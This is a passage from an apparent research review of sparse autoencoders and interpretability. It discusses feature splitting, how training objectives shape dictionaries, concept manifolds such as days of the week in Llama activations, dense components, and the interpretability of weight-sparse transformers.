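In the medium-sized dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of these cases instead. In the largest, the general latent reappeared alongside the specific ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from an L0 that is too low, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a wrong L0 produces wrong latents.

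### How much do the three predictions prove?

A cosine similarity of 0.7 between two directions would practically never occur by chance in 3,072 dimensions, so the matches are real. But the standard is lenient, since about half of each direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the other. Latents can also be compared by their activation patterns. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and identical activation patterns, even if both autoencoders reconstruct their inputs perfectly.

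Matches can also be lopsided. Suvorikova and colleagues trained 2 autoencoders on a small model trained on children's stories and compared two latents, one from each, that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method, which distributes each latent's activity over its counterparts in the other autoencoder, assigned 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's activity. It is hard to say whether the two latents represent the same feature, and a yes-or-no count of matches hides this problem.

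The comparison with PCA shows that similar data alone don't make every method return similar directions, but it doesn't show that the shared directions are the network's own features. PCA directions must be perpendicular and depend heavily on which topics are common. A method that groups similar texts might also return similar directions from different collections, even if the network didn't build its vectors from a sparse dictionary.

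A larger limitation is that the measurements cover only embedding models. An embedding model summarises a text's content, whereas the residual stream of a model that generates text also carries signals such as token position and uncertainty about the next word, which seem to be the least sparse. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. Until someone tests them, the results support the sparse dictionary account for text embeddings rather than for language models in general.

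There is some evidence that the features are not specific to one embedding model. In the largest autoencoders for Gemini and Nemotron, about 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, had an activation correlation of at least 0.7 with a latent in the other. At a threshold of 0.5, the number rose to 27,000, or 21%.

### How the objective shapes the dictionary

Some apparent properties of features may come from the autoencoder's training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet when training penalises the L1 norm, whatever the data.

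One result is that two latents can't be stable if one is active only when the other is. For example, a dictionary can't keep both a latent that is active on every dog and a latent for Labradors. Instead, it shows either splitting, with one latent for each breed, or absorption. Dorrell concludes that splitting and absorption aren't evidence that the network itself lacks general features.

The L1 penalty has this effect because whenever two latents are active on the same input, a third could replace both at a lower penalty. For example, two latents along the axes reconstruct the activation vector (1, 1) with activations of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. One latent pointing in the vector's direction needs an activation of only 1.41. With an unlimited dictionary, splitting continues until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent.

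This seems to contradict the finding that general latents return in large dictionaries, but the two results use different objectives. Peng and colleagues used TopK, which doesn't penalize the size of activations. If both latents fit within the limit of k, replacing them with one doesn't improve the objective. The same network could therefore seem to have a hierarchy of features or only a long list of specific ones, depending on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity.

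Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million pairs, none violated it on web text like the autoencoder's training data. Some pairs did on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. A latent for French loan words in English was active so widely in French text that it was active whenever another latent was. In code, a latent that represented islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation. The dictionary was therefore adapted to its training text, and its latents didn't keep the same meanings elsewhere. The overlap of 26% to 59% between datasets is low enough to allow such differences.

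### Features that need more than one direction

The account assumes that each feature has a single direction, but some concepts seem to need several. Days of the week, for example, form a loop, because Monday comes again after Sunday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for days, colours, ages and temperatures. Similar values were close together on smooth, often curved shapes, which they call manifolds.

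They propose a broader account in which each activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, fᵢ converts it to a vector, and only a few manifolds contribute to each input. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the same as the sparse dictionary account. The broader account is still sparse, but it allows the direction of a manifold's contribution to change with mᵢ.

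For example, if the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle, an autoencoder can represent them with seven latents, one for each day, of which one is active at a time. It can also use four latents, for the positive and negative directions of two axes, with up to two active at a time. Both codes reconstruct the points exactly, so we can't infer the number of concepts from the number of active latents. The axes are also arbitrary, because any rotation of them works equally well.

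Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoders on the Llama activations with 64 to 256 active latents. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions, whereas an autoencoder that represented the manifold as a unit would use the same small group of latents for all its points. Individual latents mostly covered parts of the manifold. On the manifold of calendar years, for example, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade.

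This could explain why different runs learn different latents, since there are many ways to divide a curve into parts. It could also explain why changing a single latent often fails to steer a model, because the change moves the activation off the curve.

To test whether the model uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from the average position of one value to that of another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's outputs changed smoothly along the way. This shows that the positions affect its outputs, but it is weak evidence against separate directions, because a mixture of a "Wednesday" feature and a "Thursday" feature could produce the same gradual change.

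Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with atomic features. If the strengths of several features are correlated, their sums can lie on a curve even when the features' directions are unrelated. In their embedding models, small sets of latents reproduced the shapes for dates and colours. The formula may therefore still hold, but it isn't necessarily useful for interpretation. If a group of latents has a clear meaning only as a whole, listing the active ones separately doesn't explain much.

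### Adding a dense part

The dense signals that Sun and colleagues found, such as position and uncertainty, don't strictly contradict the formula, which limits how many features are active on an input but not how often each one is active. With K = 50, for example, ten features could be active on every token and the other 40 could change from token to token.

Dense latents undermine the argument for unique features, which requires inputs on which each feature is absent. Opposed pairs, which are common among dense latents, also fit poorly with the version of the sparse dictionary account that Peng and colleagues tested. Two exactly opposite directions cancel out when both are active at equal strength, and Peng and colleagues' definition rules out such cancellation.

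A mixed model gives up sparsity for part of the activation:

x = Az + Uy

Az is still the sparse sum. U contains a small number r of directions, and all the entries of y can be nonzero on every input. Engels and colleagues suggest adding such a dense channel to sparse autoencoders, because the predictable part of the autoencoders' error indicates that some subspaces are hard to code sparsely. They also cite earlier work in signal processing that combines sparse and dense codes.

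The experiments that removed the dense subspace or a single dominant direction before training are consistent with a mixed model. But a mixed model is easier to fit than a purely sparse one, and with r = d it could reproduce any data. A fair test would count the dense directions as part of the description and check whether a few of them allow a much smaller K. Those experiments didn't measure this.

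Even this may be too simple. Engels and colleagues cite an argument that the evidence supports only a weak hypothesis, in which networks represent *some* features as directions. That hypothesis doesn't imply that a complete sparse dictionary exists.

### Looking for sparsity in the weights

Some researchers train networks with sparse weights instead of looking for a sparse description of dense activations. If a neuron has only a few connections, there is less to explain about what it computes. This approach doesn't depend on the sparse dictionary account being true of ordinary networks.

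In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many individual weights have a simple explanation. They studied a Python code model in which about 99% of the weights are zero and a short-story model in which about 98% are. They compared these with Pythia-70M and a dense story model that has the same architecture as the sparse one.

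To test a weight, the researchers set it to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program describing when the weight mattered. The program passed if restoring the weight only where the program applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The program could apply to no more than half of all tokens. The researchers repeated the test on ten new samples of text to check that the program still worked.

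| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Python code, sparse weights | 15% |
| Stories, sparse weights | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense weights | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense weights | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they share an architecture and a type of text. A much larger share of the sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained. But if that model is similarly sparse in all layers, the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights and about eight times as many explainable ones. The sparse model's advantage is that it has far fewer unexplained weights, though about 90% of its nonzero weights still lack a reliable explanation.

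Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that other researchers instead break the weights of dense networks into learned components, as autoencoders break activations into latents. A known problem is that these components may reflect the objective used to learn them as well as the network's own computation.
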